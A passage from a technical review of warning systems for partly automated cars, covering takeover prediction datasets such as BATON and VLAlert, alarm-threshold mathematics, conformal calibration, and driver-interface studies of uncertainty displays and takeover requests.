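Another approach is to train a network on recordings of what happened before real drivers took control. For *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 204.9 hours of everyday driving from 173 volunteers in 108 models of car. A device on each windscreen filmed the road and the driver, and recorded the car's speed, steering, pedals and radar. Nearly all the recorded changes of control involved the driver-assistance software openpilot for steering and the car's own adaptive cruise control for speed. These are Level 2 systems, so the driver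 had to watch the road throughout.

The researchers tested prediction models on a fixed part of the collection, with 162.1 hours of driving and 3,593 changes of control. The driver switched the automation on in 1,800 of these, and control returned to the driver in the other 1,793. Drivers started at least 92.5% of the takeovers themselves. The models received five seconds of data and, in the main version of the test, had to predict whether control would change in the next three seconds. The 20 drivers in the final test were not in the training data. In a separate task, the models had to identify what the car was doing, such as braking or changing lanes.

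A driver who takes over usually presses a pedal or turns the wheel before the automation switches off, so a model that receives these inputs can score well by recognising that a takeover has already begun. Wang and colleagues therefore split the takeover task into detection and anticipation. For detection, the model received the driver's inputs. For anticipation, it received no pedal inputs or measurements of the driver's force on the wheel, and any data from before a takeover stopped at least one second before the driver's first action.

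The table gives the best result for each task. Average precision summarises a model's precision over all possible thresholds. A model that guessed at random would have an average precision about equal to the share of cases in which control changed.

| Task | Average precision, guessing | Average precision, best model | Events caught at one false alarm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict that the driver will switch the automation on | 0.148 | 0.335 | 7% |
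| Detect a takeover, with the driver's inputs | 0.120 | 0.514 | 28% |
| Anticipate a takeover, before the driver's inputs | 0.035 | 0.070 | 2% |

The best detection model caught 61 of 217 takeovers (28%) in about 16 hours of driving, at one false alarm per hour. Allowing more false alarms helped little, and the best result at two per hour was 32%. For half of the takeovers it caught, the model first warned about three seconds ahead, which was the maximum possible because the models only had to predict the next three seconds.

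Even these three seconds might not help a driver, who could already be braking or turning the wheel when the warning came. The anticipation task is closer to what a warning system needs to do, and the best model predicted only two of 92 takeovers. Wang and colleagues tried longer recordings of up to 60 seconds, video features and larger networks, but none of these changes raised the score above 0.070. They conclude that the data contain little information about a coming takeover, and suggest that tracking the driver's gaze or physiology might help.

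Detection results also varied by type of takeover. Average precision, counting each event once, was 0.72 when only the automatic steering switched off, but 0.05 when the steering and speed control switched off together, the type the researchers consider most important for safety.

BATON also tested a predictor already in cars, openpilot's driving model, which estimates the probability of its own disengagement at five points in the near future. BATON recovered these estimates from the logs of 26 routes, five of which were in the final test. On those five, openpilot's estimates had an average precision of 0.293, compared with 0.122 for guessing and 0.771 for one of BATON's own models. BATON's model received the driver's inputs, so its higher score does not show that it could predict takeovers further ahead. The comparison covered only 30 takeovers, and only three were suitable for the anticipation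 task, too few to compare the two predictors on that task.

### Takeovers without danger

Drivers also take over for comfort, to change route or for no clear reason, so a network that learns from takeovers may learn to predict harmless events. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses takeovers to improve a robotaxi's driving, addresses this problem by applying density to the movements of other road users instead of to the appearance of the scene. A generative model samples 1,000 places where each person or vehicle might be one second later, and the program fits a density to them. If the real position has an estimated probability below 0.01%, the program treats that movement as a possible reason for the takeover. If no road user moved unexpectedly, it classifies the takeover as casual.

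This kind of score could catch some dangers in scenes that look familiar. For example, a child's sudden run into the road may be an improbable movement, even though a child on the pavement is an ordinary sight. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicted that a pedestrian would give way, and the program flagged when the pedestrian sped up instead.

Zhou and colleagues tested the classification of casual takeovers on 2,400 frames of normal driving. The program found no unexpected movement in 92.5% of them, or in 99.7% when it ignored everything more than 20 metres away. These figures measure how often the program flags nothing in normal traffic, not how well it can tell why a driver intervened, because the frames did not come from real takeovers. At two frames a second, the remaining 0.3% would produce a flagged frame about every three minutes.

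### VLAlert: silent, observe or alert

A warning system may need more time to judge an ambiguous scene. In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), who also worked on BATON, present VLAlert, a system that can wait for more evidence. Once a second, it examines eight frames of video from a car's front camera and chooses to stay silent, observe or alert.

VLAlert's choice of "silent", "observe" or "alert" affects which frames it examines next. After "silent", it spreads the eight frames over a long period, which gives context. After "alert", it takes them from a short recent period, which shows fast movements more clearly. After "observe", it uses a medium period with a mixture of close and wide spacing. VLAlert does not warn the driver while it is observing.

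A vision-language model writes a short description of the possible danger in each frame. Smaller networks use the model's internal numbers for that description to estimate the danger and choose an action. The researchers trained the system on 6,406 clips, mostly of accidents and near-accidents. They labelled the last five seconds before an event "alert", and any earlier period in which the danger was already visible "observe". To limit false alarms, the system moves directly from silent to alert only if it gives "alert" a probability above 60%, and it warns the driver only after two "alert" decisions in a row.

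The test that most resembles a takeover warning used 20-second clips from cars with driver assistance, each with the driver's takeover at the midpoint. Of 285 clips, the researchers kept the 221 in which the driver took over mainly for safety. VLAlert issued an alert in the five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of these clips, compared with 74.2% for Open-BADAS, a collision predictor. The first alert in that period came an average of 3.9 seconds before the takeover for VLAlert and 3.5 seconds for Open-BADAS.

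These clips cannot show how many false alarms a driver would hear per hour. Every clip contains a takeover, so a device that sounded all the time would score 100%. The clips include only about 37 minutes of driving before the takeovers, all within ten seconds of a moment when a driver saw danger. To measure the hourly rate, the researchers would have to run the system through many hours of ordinary driving and count the alarms that sounded when nothing happened. BATON did this with its own models, so its 28% and VLAlert's 88.7% are not comparable.

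Another VLAlert test, on 1,219 clips, does give some evidence about false alarms. About a third of the clips contained no accident or other dangerous event. VLAlert's precision was 18.8%, so more than four out of five of its "alert" decisions came outside the period before an event. Open-BADAS had a precision of 18.4%. Precision would probably be much lower in ordinary driving, where dangerous events are far rarer.

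The option to observe made only a small difference. The system had an average precision of 0.184 when it could choose between silent, observe and alert. When the researchers retrained it to choose only between silent and alert, it scored 0.175 with the "observe" examples relabelled as silent and 0.179 with them relabelled as alert.

### What each approach misses

Learned hazard predictors need examples of hazards to train on, and may fail on kinds that were rare in those examples. In a simulated test with roadside cameras, VLAlert did worst on single-vehicle crashes. Its training descriptions focused on other road users and included less about the car's own motion.

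A failure predictor's performance can depend heavily on the failures it was trained on. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) altered the camera images of a simulated robot that followed written instructions. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a simple classifier on the robot network's internal activity to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. In failed runs with the black rectangle, it distinguished those steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. When the image was shifted sideways instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Both AUROCs may be too high, because the tests reused the tasks and starting positions from training. With unaltered images, the classifier produced an average of 3.3 warnings per run.

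A colour change of the same nominal strength as the black rectangle caused no failures in 100 runs, though a monitor for unfamiliar images might have raised an alarm in every run. The result is odd, however, because the robot failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images.

Takeover recordings also leave out the dangers that drivers failed to notice, which are the ones where a warning is most valuable. Such a case may end in a crash, or in a lucky escape with no takeover to learn from. A network trained only on takeovers could therefore become good at predicting the dangers that drivers would notice without a warning.

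A novelty monitor can be trained without examples of failure. FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, learns from successful robot runs, and a car maker could similarly train a monitor before any of its cars had crashed in fog. But the monitor can't distinguish harmless unfamiliar features from dangerous ones, and nothing in its training makes it react to a familiar danger.

A car could use both kinds of monitor. If it sounded an alarm when either detected a problem, it might catch both the fog and the child, but the driver would hear the false alarms from both. If it sounded an alarm only when both detected one, it could ignore the purple building, but it would miss the child.

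## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

Every monitor described so far produces a score, and a designer has to decide how high that score must be to alert the driver. A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The best setting depends on how well the score separates failures from safe driving, how rare failures are, and what the driver does after the alarm.

### False alarms against misses

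Signal detection theory uses mathematics to describe decisions based on noisy evidence. Suppose a monitor scores each minute of driving. The scores for ordinary minutes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores for minutes that lead to a failure follow a curve of the same width with a mean of 2. Because the curves overlap, every threshold produces some mistakes.

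| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in other minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

Changing the threshold only moves the designer from one row to another. To improve both columns at once, engineers need a score that separates the two curves better. The usual measure of separation is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of failures caught and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Every row of the table has a d′ of 2.

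SelfOracle's variational monitor caught 77% of failures and raised false alarms in 12% of safe windows in altered weather. If its scores were normally distributed, those rates would put safe and failure scores 1.9 standard deviations apart (d′ = 1.9). But the window counts suggest that the false-alarm rate was actually 53%, which would lower d′ to about 0.7.

### What a false alarm costs

An alarm is worth sounding if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let p be the probability that a failure is coming, C the cost of a false alarm, and B the net benefit of a correct one compared with silence. An alarm gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, which means

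p > C / (C + B)

If a correct alarm does 99 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the car should alert the driver whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1%. If it does only nine times as much good, the threshold should be 10%.

The benefit depends on the driver as well as the monitor. If a driver responds to only half the alarms, B falls by half and the 1% cut-off rises to about 2%. An alarm has little benefit if the driver is already braking, and none if it comes too late.

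The penalty assigned to an alarm can also vary. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish false alarms from unnecessary alarms. False alarms sound at random, and the driver cannot interpret them. Unnecessary alarms sound in situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. A designer might penalize the two differently.

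The rule needs a probability, and a novelty score is not one. To convert it, the designer has to know how often each score occurs before failures and in safe driving. The rule then becomes

f₁(s) / f₀(s) > (C / B) · (1 − π) / π

where f₁(s) and f₀(s) are the heights of the failure curve and the safe curve at the score s, and π is the share of minutes that hold a failure. In the bell-curve example, suppose that π is one in 1,000 and B is 99 times C. The right-hand side is then about 10, and the best threshold is 2.16. At that setting, the monitor catches 44% of failures and gives a false alarm in 1.6% of other minutes.

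At this threshold, about 97% of alarms are false, but the rule still recommends it because one correct alarm outweighs 99 false ones. The calculation treats the harm from each false alarm as fixed, although frequent false alarms can weaken a driver's response to later alarms.

### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if failures are rare enough. Suppose again that one minute in 1,000 holds a real failure, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures with false alarms in 1% of other minutes. In 100,000 minutes of driving, there are 100 failures and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 minutes, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are correct, or about 8%. In general,

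precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

If the false-alarm rate is 0.01% instead of 1%, there are only about 10 false alarms and precision rises to 90%. But if failures are also ten times rarer, at one minute in 10,000, precision drops to 47%.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of alarms would come before an actual collision, even though engineers had developed sensitive systems with low false-alarm rates.

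False alarms add up when a monitor makes many decisions a minute. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each decision is independent and has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the driver hears about 360 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.003% per decision.

A false-alarm rate therefore means little without a unit of time. For BATON, Wang and colleagues measured false alarms per hour and found that every model they tried for anticipating takeovers scored close to chance.

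### When a person checks the alarm

The threshold that works best for a monitor alone may not be the best for a monitor and a person together. Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed this in *Systems with Human Monitors*, using a mathematical model of workplaces such as flight decks and power-plant control rooms. In the model, an automatic monitor alerts an operator, who can examine the evidence and confirm or reject the alarm. Performance depended strongly on how the monitor's threshold interacted with the operator's strategy. Designers usually optimised the monitor's own detection and false-alarm rates, which did not give the best overall results. Sorkin and Woods recommended taking the operator's workload into account.

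The best threshold depends partly on the driver's workload, as an invented example shows. A monitor might catch 95% of failures at a loose threshold and 70% at a strict one. If the driver checks every alarm and acts correctly on 90% of the real ones, the driver averts 86% of failures at the loose threshold and 63% at the strict one. But if the loose threshold triggers so many alarms that a busy driver checks only half of them, the driver averts only 43% of failures, and the strict threshold is better.

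In the Sorkin and Woods model, the operator and the monitor receive partly correlated evidence. For example, fog that confuses a car's camera also hides the road from the driver, so looking up after the alarm gives the driver less new information than it would if the camera lens were dirty.

### Conformal calibration

Engineers rarely have enough recorded failures to estimate the failure curve, but they have plenty of data from normal driving, which they can use to set a threshold with a chosen false-alarm rate. SelfOracle does this by fitting a gamma distribution to normal scores. Conformal calibration does it without assuming a particular distribution.

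Suppose that engineers have 99 scores from normal driving that they did not use to train the monitor, and that they want a false-alarm rate of 5%. They sort the scores and set the threshold at the 95th smallest. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. For n scores and a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

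k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95.

The same method can give each new input x a p-value, as Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, describe:

p(x) = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x, plus 1) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. With 99 calibration scores, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.01, so engineers need more calibration scores to set stricter false-alarm limits. At ten decisions a second, a limit of one false alarm an hour requires at least 35,999 scores.

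The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 scores that the engineers might have collected, so the true false-alarm rate for one particular set will typically differ from 5% by about 2 percentage points. The method controls only false alarms, so a monitor that produced random numbers could pass the same calibration and would catch only 5% of failures.

### Correlated frames and changed weather

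Conformal calibration assumes that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every order of these scores is equally likely. Independent samples from the same distribution meet this assumption, but driving data often do not.

Consecutive camera frames look nearly the same. At ten frames a second, 99 consecutive calibration frames cover less than ten seconds of driving, and a frame from another road may score higher than all of them. Engineers can reduce this problem by taking each calibration frame from a different drive. A single new frame from similar driving can then be exchangeable with the calibration frames. The frames just before and after it will still tend to have similar scores, so false alarms come in clusters.

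Changed weather breaks the assumption more directly. If all calibration frames show sunshine, a frame with light rain may be more likely to rank near the top, even when the car can handle the rain. The 5% limit doesn't apply to that drive. For example, the false-alarm rate of SelfOracle's variational monitor more than doubled when the weather or light changed.

Correlation between frames can also make a monitor miss a problem if it examines each frame separately. If a camera freezes on an ordinary image, every frame looks familiar. Kaur and colleagues therefore score short clips. They train a network on normal clips to identify which change was made to the order or speed of the frames, such as reversing them. Reversing a frozen clip changes nothing, so the network makes errors, which serve as the warning score.

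Their method tries several alterations and combines the resulting p-values. If the p-values are independent, two values of 0.1 combine to

0.01 × (1 − ln 0.01) ≈ 0.056

where 0.01 is their product. Two mildly unusual results together thus provide stronger evidence than either one alone. The limit on false alarms still depends on independent clips, however, and overlapping clips from the same drive are not independent.

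### Conformal tests on driving data

In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) tested conformal monitors on an emergency-braking system in the CARLA simulator. A car approached a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away, and a network trained only on images with little or no rain estimated the distance from camera images. In one run with heavier rain, its estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres and the cars collided.

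One of their monitors used a variational autoencoder. For each frame, it sampled several reconstructions and gave each one a p-value by comparing its error with those of 2,040 calibration images. It then combined the p-values into a measure of evidence:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ r · p_k^(r−1) dr

The product runs over the reconstructions, and the integral averages over different values of r, which controls how strongly a small p-value counts. At r = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Ten p-values of 0.01 multiply it by nearly ten million. The monitor adds the logarithm of the evidence to a running total, like the one in Guo and Su's monitor for traffic predictions, and sounds the alarm when the total passes a threshold.

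With ten reconstructions per frame and one choice of settings, the monitor detected all 92 runs with unfamiliar rain and gave no false alarm in the 108 ordinary runs. The average delay was 18.7 frames, or 0.93 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 26 metres. Part of the delay occurred because the rain increased gradually, so the images had barely changed when the researchers started measuring it.

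These results are promising, but they cannot establish a low hourly rate of false alarms. The ordinary run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 runs add up to about 13 minutes. A monitor that averages 14 false alarms an hour would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in that time. The researchers also searched for settings that met their targets for delay and false alarms, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

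A repeat of the test used real images from Ford, recorded at seven frames a second. The monitors were trained on a cloudy drive on freeways and bridges, and had to detect a sunny drive in a residential area. They gave no false alarms in 50 ordinary 20-second clips. With the variational autoencoder, the average detection delay was between 1.5 and 2 seconds, depending on the settings.

The conformal guarantee does not carry over to these final alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that p-values from several reconstructions of one image, or from several neighbouring frames, may not be independent and uniformly distributed. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, warns that the evidence would keep growing over a long series of correlated frames, even in familiar conditions. One remedy is to use only a short window of recent frames. The threshold on the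 combined evidence then has to come from tests on recorded drives.

### Limiting misses instead

If engineers have some examples of danger, they can reverse the calibration and limit misses. Luo, Zhao and colleagues did this for a driver alert in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021). Their program predicts how nearby traffic will move and computes a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. The alarm sounds when the score is below a threshold.

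Suppose engineers have 19 recorded cases in which another car came too close. They note the score the program predicted beforehand in each case, and set the alarm to sound unless a new score is higher than all 19. If a new dangerous case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its score has a one in 20 chance of being the highest, so the alarm has a 5% chance of missing it.

Luo and colleagues prove a general limit:

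miss rate ≤ ε + 1 / (M + 1)

Here M is the number of dangerous examples and ε is a setting the designer chooses. With 50 examples and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 7%. The paper suggests that about 30 examples are enough for a useful alarm with a 5% miss rate, whereas a standard statistical bound would require about 600 to certify that rate with 95% confidence. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because an exact calculation needs only 59 examples if a fixed monitor catches every one. The conformal limit is also a weaker guarantee, since it holds on average over possible sets of examples.

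A very strict limit on the miss rate makes the alarm useless when examples are scarce. For alarms that depend only on how scores rank, Luo and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (M + 1)ε, where M is the number of examples and ε is now the guaranteed miss rate. With nine examples and a guaranteed miss rate of 1%, the alarm would sound in at least 90% of safe cases.

A test of the method used nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration. It included only one vehicle path from each scene to avoid correlated examples. The miss rate stayed within the limit, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. A case counted as dangerous if another road user came within a chosen distance, weighted by direction, so the result does not show how many crashes the alarm would predict.

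In a second test, the alarm had to predict when a simulated robot would fail to pick up an object. At one setting it missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms in 11% of successes. At another it missed 10% and gave false alarms in 4%. The guaranteed limit on misses holds even if the safety score is worthless. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the alarm sounded in 90% to 95% of successes.

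The guarantee also does not apply separately to each kind of danger. If 5% of dangerous cases occur in fog, a monitor could miss all of those, catch the rest, and still have a miss rate of 5%. Luo and colleagues suggest that future work develop guarantees that hold whether or not it is raining.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a small drone's warning system calibrated on 25 unsafe flights. With that many, the lowest miss rate the system could guarantee was one in 26, or 3.8%. Adding safe flights to the calibration kept the guarantee and reduced false alarms.

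### Waiting for several high scores

A persistence rule sounds the alarm only after several high scores in a row. Suppose each normal frame has an independent 1% chance of a high score. At ten frames a second, an alarm that requires three high scores in a row would give a false alarm about once every 28 hours, instead of 360 times an hour.

Correlation removes most of this benefit. Suppose 1% of normal frames still have high scores, but each high score has a 90% chance of being followed by another. High scores then come in about 36 runs an hour, and 81% of those runs last at least three frames, so the driver would still hear about 29 false alarms an hour. To filter out more of them, the rule would have to wait longer than a typical run lasts.

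Waiting for several high scores in a row before raising an alarm leaves less time to react. Waiting for three instead of one delays the alarm by at least 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 miles an hour travels nearly 3 metres. The delay can be much longer if the scores fluctuate. If each frame before a failure has an independent 80% chance of a high score, three in a row take five frames on average, but ten in a row take 42. That is 4.2 seconds, most of the six seconds of warning that SelfOracle provided at best. VLAlert makes only one decision a second, so its rule of two "alert" decisions in a row delays the alarm by at least a second.

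A less strict rule might require eight high scores out of the last ten, so that one low score does not restart the count. A brief dip doesn't restart an average or running total either, and very high scores raise these measures more than slightly high ones do.

In the braking simulation, Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a monitor that measured how far each image's features were from those of normal images and combined the evidence from several frames. With a window of ten frames, raising the threshold from 12 to 14 removed the only false alarm but increased the average delay from 14.4 to 17.8 frames. A car at 100 km/h travels nearly 5 metres in that extra time. With a window of 20 frames and a threshold of 17, the monitor also gave no false alarms, and the delay was 13.3 frames. A longer window can shorten the delay if the monitor adds up the evidence instead of requiring every frame to have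 a high score.

Collision warnings involve the same tradeoff. Jones notes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier alert gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor may be wrong or the hazard may disappear. A designer therefore has to choose the threshold and the persistence rule together. One way is to replay many hours of ordinary driving and recorded failures, then compare each setting's false alarms per hour and the share of failures for which its alarm leaves enough time to act.

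## What should the alert say, and how early?

A designer who has a warning score and a threshold still has to choose what the driver will see, hear or feel. One option is a takeover request, a single alert that sounds or appears when the score passes the threshold and tells the driver to resume control. Another is an uncertainty display, which shows throughout the drive how confident the automation is, for example as a row of bars. A display can give much earlier notice than a takeover request, but only if the driver looks at it. It also leaves drivers to judge how many bars justify putting down the phone, whereas the designer decides when a takeover request calls for their attention.

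### Displays that made takeovers safer

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) had participants work on other tasks in a driving simulator while a highly automated car drove. Only some participants saw a symbol of an uncertain face in the instrument cluster when the situation was unclear. Everyone drove with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision, which is the time left before an impact if nothing changes. They were also more aware that the automation could fail, yet they rated it as more trustworthy. Drivers may trust a system more if they can tell when to rely on it. The researchers controlled the automation's reliability and scripted when the symbol appeared, so the study did not test a symbol triggered by a learned model's score.

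In the same year, Helldin, Falkman, Riveiro and Davidsson tested a display with seven bars, one for each level of uncertainty. They had 59 drivers drive in simulated snow, one group with the bars and one without. According to *Automation transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), the drivers with the bars could spend longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks, yet they took over faster. The automation was again simulated, and no learned model controlled the bars. With a real monitor, the extra time looking away could be dangerous, because a driver who relies on a low reading to look away has no protection when the monitor misses a failure, as SelfOracle did with 23% of them.

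Kunze and colleagues then ran their own simulator experiment with 34 people. The car drove itself along a British motorway at 70 miles an hour for 20 minutes while the driver searched for shapes on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to about 90. One group saw a beating heart beside a number that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen also turned red for half a second whenever the rate went up. The researchers calculated the heart rate from the fog they had programmed, so this display was scripted too.

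Near the end, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle while another was overtaking on the right. Both groups received an audible and visual takeover request seven seconds before the collision. The table shows how they responded. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Measure | With display | Without display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
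| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s | 0.77 |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² | 0.96 |
| Time until the driver first steered or used a pedal | 2.09 s | 2.36 s | Not significant |

The display group did not react much faster, but they kept a larger safety margin and swerved less sharply. They had also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation partway through, which suggests they were better prepared when the request came. With only 34 people, however, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on time to collision runs from about 0.1 (negligible) to 1.5 (very large).

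The experiment also does not show whether the benefit came from the display itself or from the earlier notice it gave. The fog was at its thickest and the heart at its fastest for the whole 40 seconds before the takeover request. Drivers with the display therefore had 47 seconds' notice of the collision, while the others had seven unless they looked up and noticed the fog. A single chime at the start of the fog might have worked as well, which researchers could test by comparing it with the display.

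### What a display costs the driver

Drivers spent about 12% of their viewing time on the heartbeat display before the takeover request. They completed fewer searches on the tablet than the group without the display, even in clear air. They also reported significantly more effort, and in interviews they particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking over long periods if the car was driving safely.

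At Level 3, where drivers may look away from the road, a display that needs constant checking removes part of the benefit of automation. At Level 2, such a display can conflict with the systems that monitor the driver's eyes. Under *UN Regulation No 171*, the UNECE rules for driver assistance, the dashboard and instrument panel do not count as areas relevant to driving, so a driver who looked at an uncertainty display there for five seconds would receive a request to look back at the road.

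A confidence value can also slow down a decision. Peintner, Manger and Riener (2022), in *Can you rely on me?*, had 49 people ride in a simulated car whose prediction of a pedestrian's behavior was uncertain. The car displayed its planned action, and participants could enter their own decision to stop or drive on. They took longer to enter a decision when the display included a confidence value, and longest when the value was low. They also trusted the system less and found it less usable when the value was shown. The confidence values were part of the simulated scenario, not the output of a real perception network.

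A low value prompts the driver to reconsider, which takes time. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels 13 metres in each extra second. A slower decision may also be better, but a display that requires the driver to weigh a probability is poorly suited to the last few seconds before a collision. In the experiment by Kunze and colleagues, drivers had most of a minute to take in the information, and the command to take over was separate.

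### Benefits that depend on the situation

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, studied how drivers learn to use such a display. Their 40 volunteers, aged 39 to 65, drove a simulated Level 2 car in several sessions over three weeks. One group had a basic visual display. The other had sounds from the headrest, forces and vibrations in the steering wheel, and an indicator of how close the automation was to its limits. The automation could suspend itself in sharp bends, in traffic jams, in fog, or where lane markings had worn away.

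The richer interface improved attention, trust and awareness of what the automation was doing, but only in some of these situations. Drivers also learned more about the automation's limits, though this did not necessarily make them drive better after a takeover. Because the second group received sound, vibration and the indicator together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Only volunteers with a positive attitude to automation could take part, so more sceptical drivers might respond differently.

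The indicator did not use a learned model, but it was more than a script. In bends, it could work from the sideways acceleration that the car was about to experience:

a = v² / r

where v is the speed and r is the radius of the bend. Suppose that the steering assistance can handle up to 3 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 25 metres per second towards a bend with a radius of 250 metres will need 2.5, or 83% of the limit. If the radius is 200 metres, it will need about 3.1, and the driver will have to steer. The car can calculate this from a map long before it reaches the bend. A monitor that scores camera images has no such forecast, because it cannot react to fog until the fog appears in the images.

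More information can also distract. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025) compared three head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road. All three showed what the car had detected, but not how uncertain it was. The first showed a simple drawing of the lane and the driver's own car, the second added surrounding vehicles and several lanes, and the third used augmented reality to place markings over the real road. The 18 young drivers did best with augmented reality in complicated scenes, but its advantage shrank in simpler ones. They looked most often at the drawing with surrounding vehicles, and took longer to take over with it than with augmented reality. The paper reports this difference in takeover time as significant, but its p-value of 0.09 is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

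None of these experiments gave drivers the score of a real learned model. The heartbeat sped up only when the fog thickened, and the one takeover came when it was fastest. SelfOracle's alarm, by contrast, may have been on during about half of the safe driving in altered weather. A heartbeat based on its score might be fast for much of a safe drive in the rain, and drivers might soon stop checking it.

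### Sound, vibration and light

A visual alert has no effect on a driver who is looking elsewhere. Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, and vibration reaches them even in a noisy car if they are touching the part that vibrates. Monsaingeon and colleagues cite earlier research in which short abstract sounds helped drivers return to the driving task, and forces or vibrations in the steering wheel were easy to understand and produced quick responses. However, drivers can't feel the wheel vibrate if their hands are off it. A brief pulse of the brakes avoids this problem because everyone in the car feels it.

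Light is better suited to non-urgent information. A coloured strip near the driver's line of sight can show a gradual change without the driver having to look directly at it. Kunze and colleagues suggest using peripheral vision to reduce the effort their heartbeat display required. Monsaingeon and colleagues also intended their indicator for peripheral vision, but noted that any added visual information can capture attention and increase mental workload.

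*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a combination of signals for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that drives the car on motorways and similar roads. A takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, must include a visual signal and either a sound or a haptic signal (one the driver feels). Within four seconds it must include a haptic signal unless the car is stationary. The car must also switch off any film or other entertainment on its built-in screens as soon as the request begins, though the driver may still be distracted by a phone.

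### Why alerts come in stages

A gentle alert does less harm than a loud one when it is false, so a designer can use it at a lower probability of failure. Suppose that a false takeover request costs 1 unit and a correct one gains 9. By the rule for thresholds given earlier, the request is better than silence if the probability of failure, p, is above 10%. A small amber light might cost only 0.1 when it is wrong and gain 4.9 when it is right, because some drivers will not notice it. The light is better than silence above 2%. The request is better than the light when

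9p − (1 − p) > 4.9p − 0.1(1 − p)

which means when p is above 18%. With these invented figures, the car should do nothing below 2%, show the light between 2% and 18%, and sound the request above 18%. Adding the light raises the threshold for the loud alert from 10% to 18%, so the driver hears fewer loud false alarms.

The heartbeat experiment gives some support for using several levels. With each improvement in visibility, drivers with the display reported more trust and completed more searches. Drivers without it reported about the same trust in thick fog as in clear air. Kunze and colleagues take this as evidence that several levels help people tell how capable the automation is at different times. But no group had a two-level display, so the experiment does not show that four levels are better than two.

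Alerts can also escalate in stages, each stronger than the last. This helps when the driver has missed the first alert, but every stage uses up some of the lead time. UNECE therefore lets a Level 2 car go directly to its strongest warning, the "direct control alert", when its steering is about to fail. This alert signals the driver to take over the steering at once, and in some cases the speed as well.

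### A reason or only a command

An alert can state a cause, such as "cameras blinded", or only an action, such as "take the wheel". The United Nations regulation gives priority to the action. A takeover request must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and the manufacturer may add text. When the car begins to stop itself, the signal must become more urgent, for example by flashing the picture in red. The Level 2 rules also require messages that help the driver understand the system's state, its abilities and the driver's task. Neither regulation requires a takeover request to include its cause.

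The reason for an alert matters most when the driver cannot see the problem. In the heartbeat experiment, a car at 70 miles an hour was about 220 metres from the stopped vehicle when the takeover request came, but visibility was only about 90 metres, so a driver who looked up at once would have seen only fog. If the driver had not braked, the stopped vehicle would have come into view about three seconds before the collision. A driver alerted with "Stopped vehicle ahead" would have known to brake, whereas a picture of hands on a wheel might suggest only steering.

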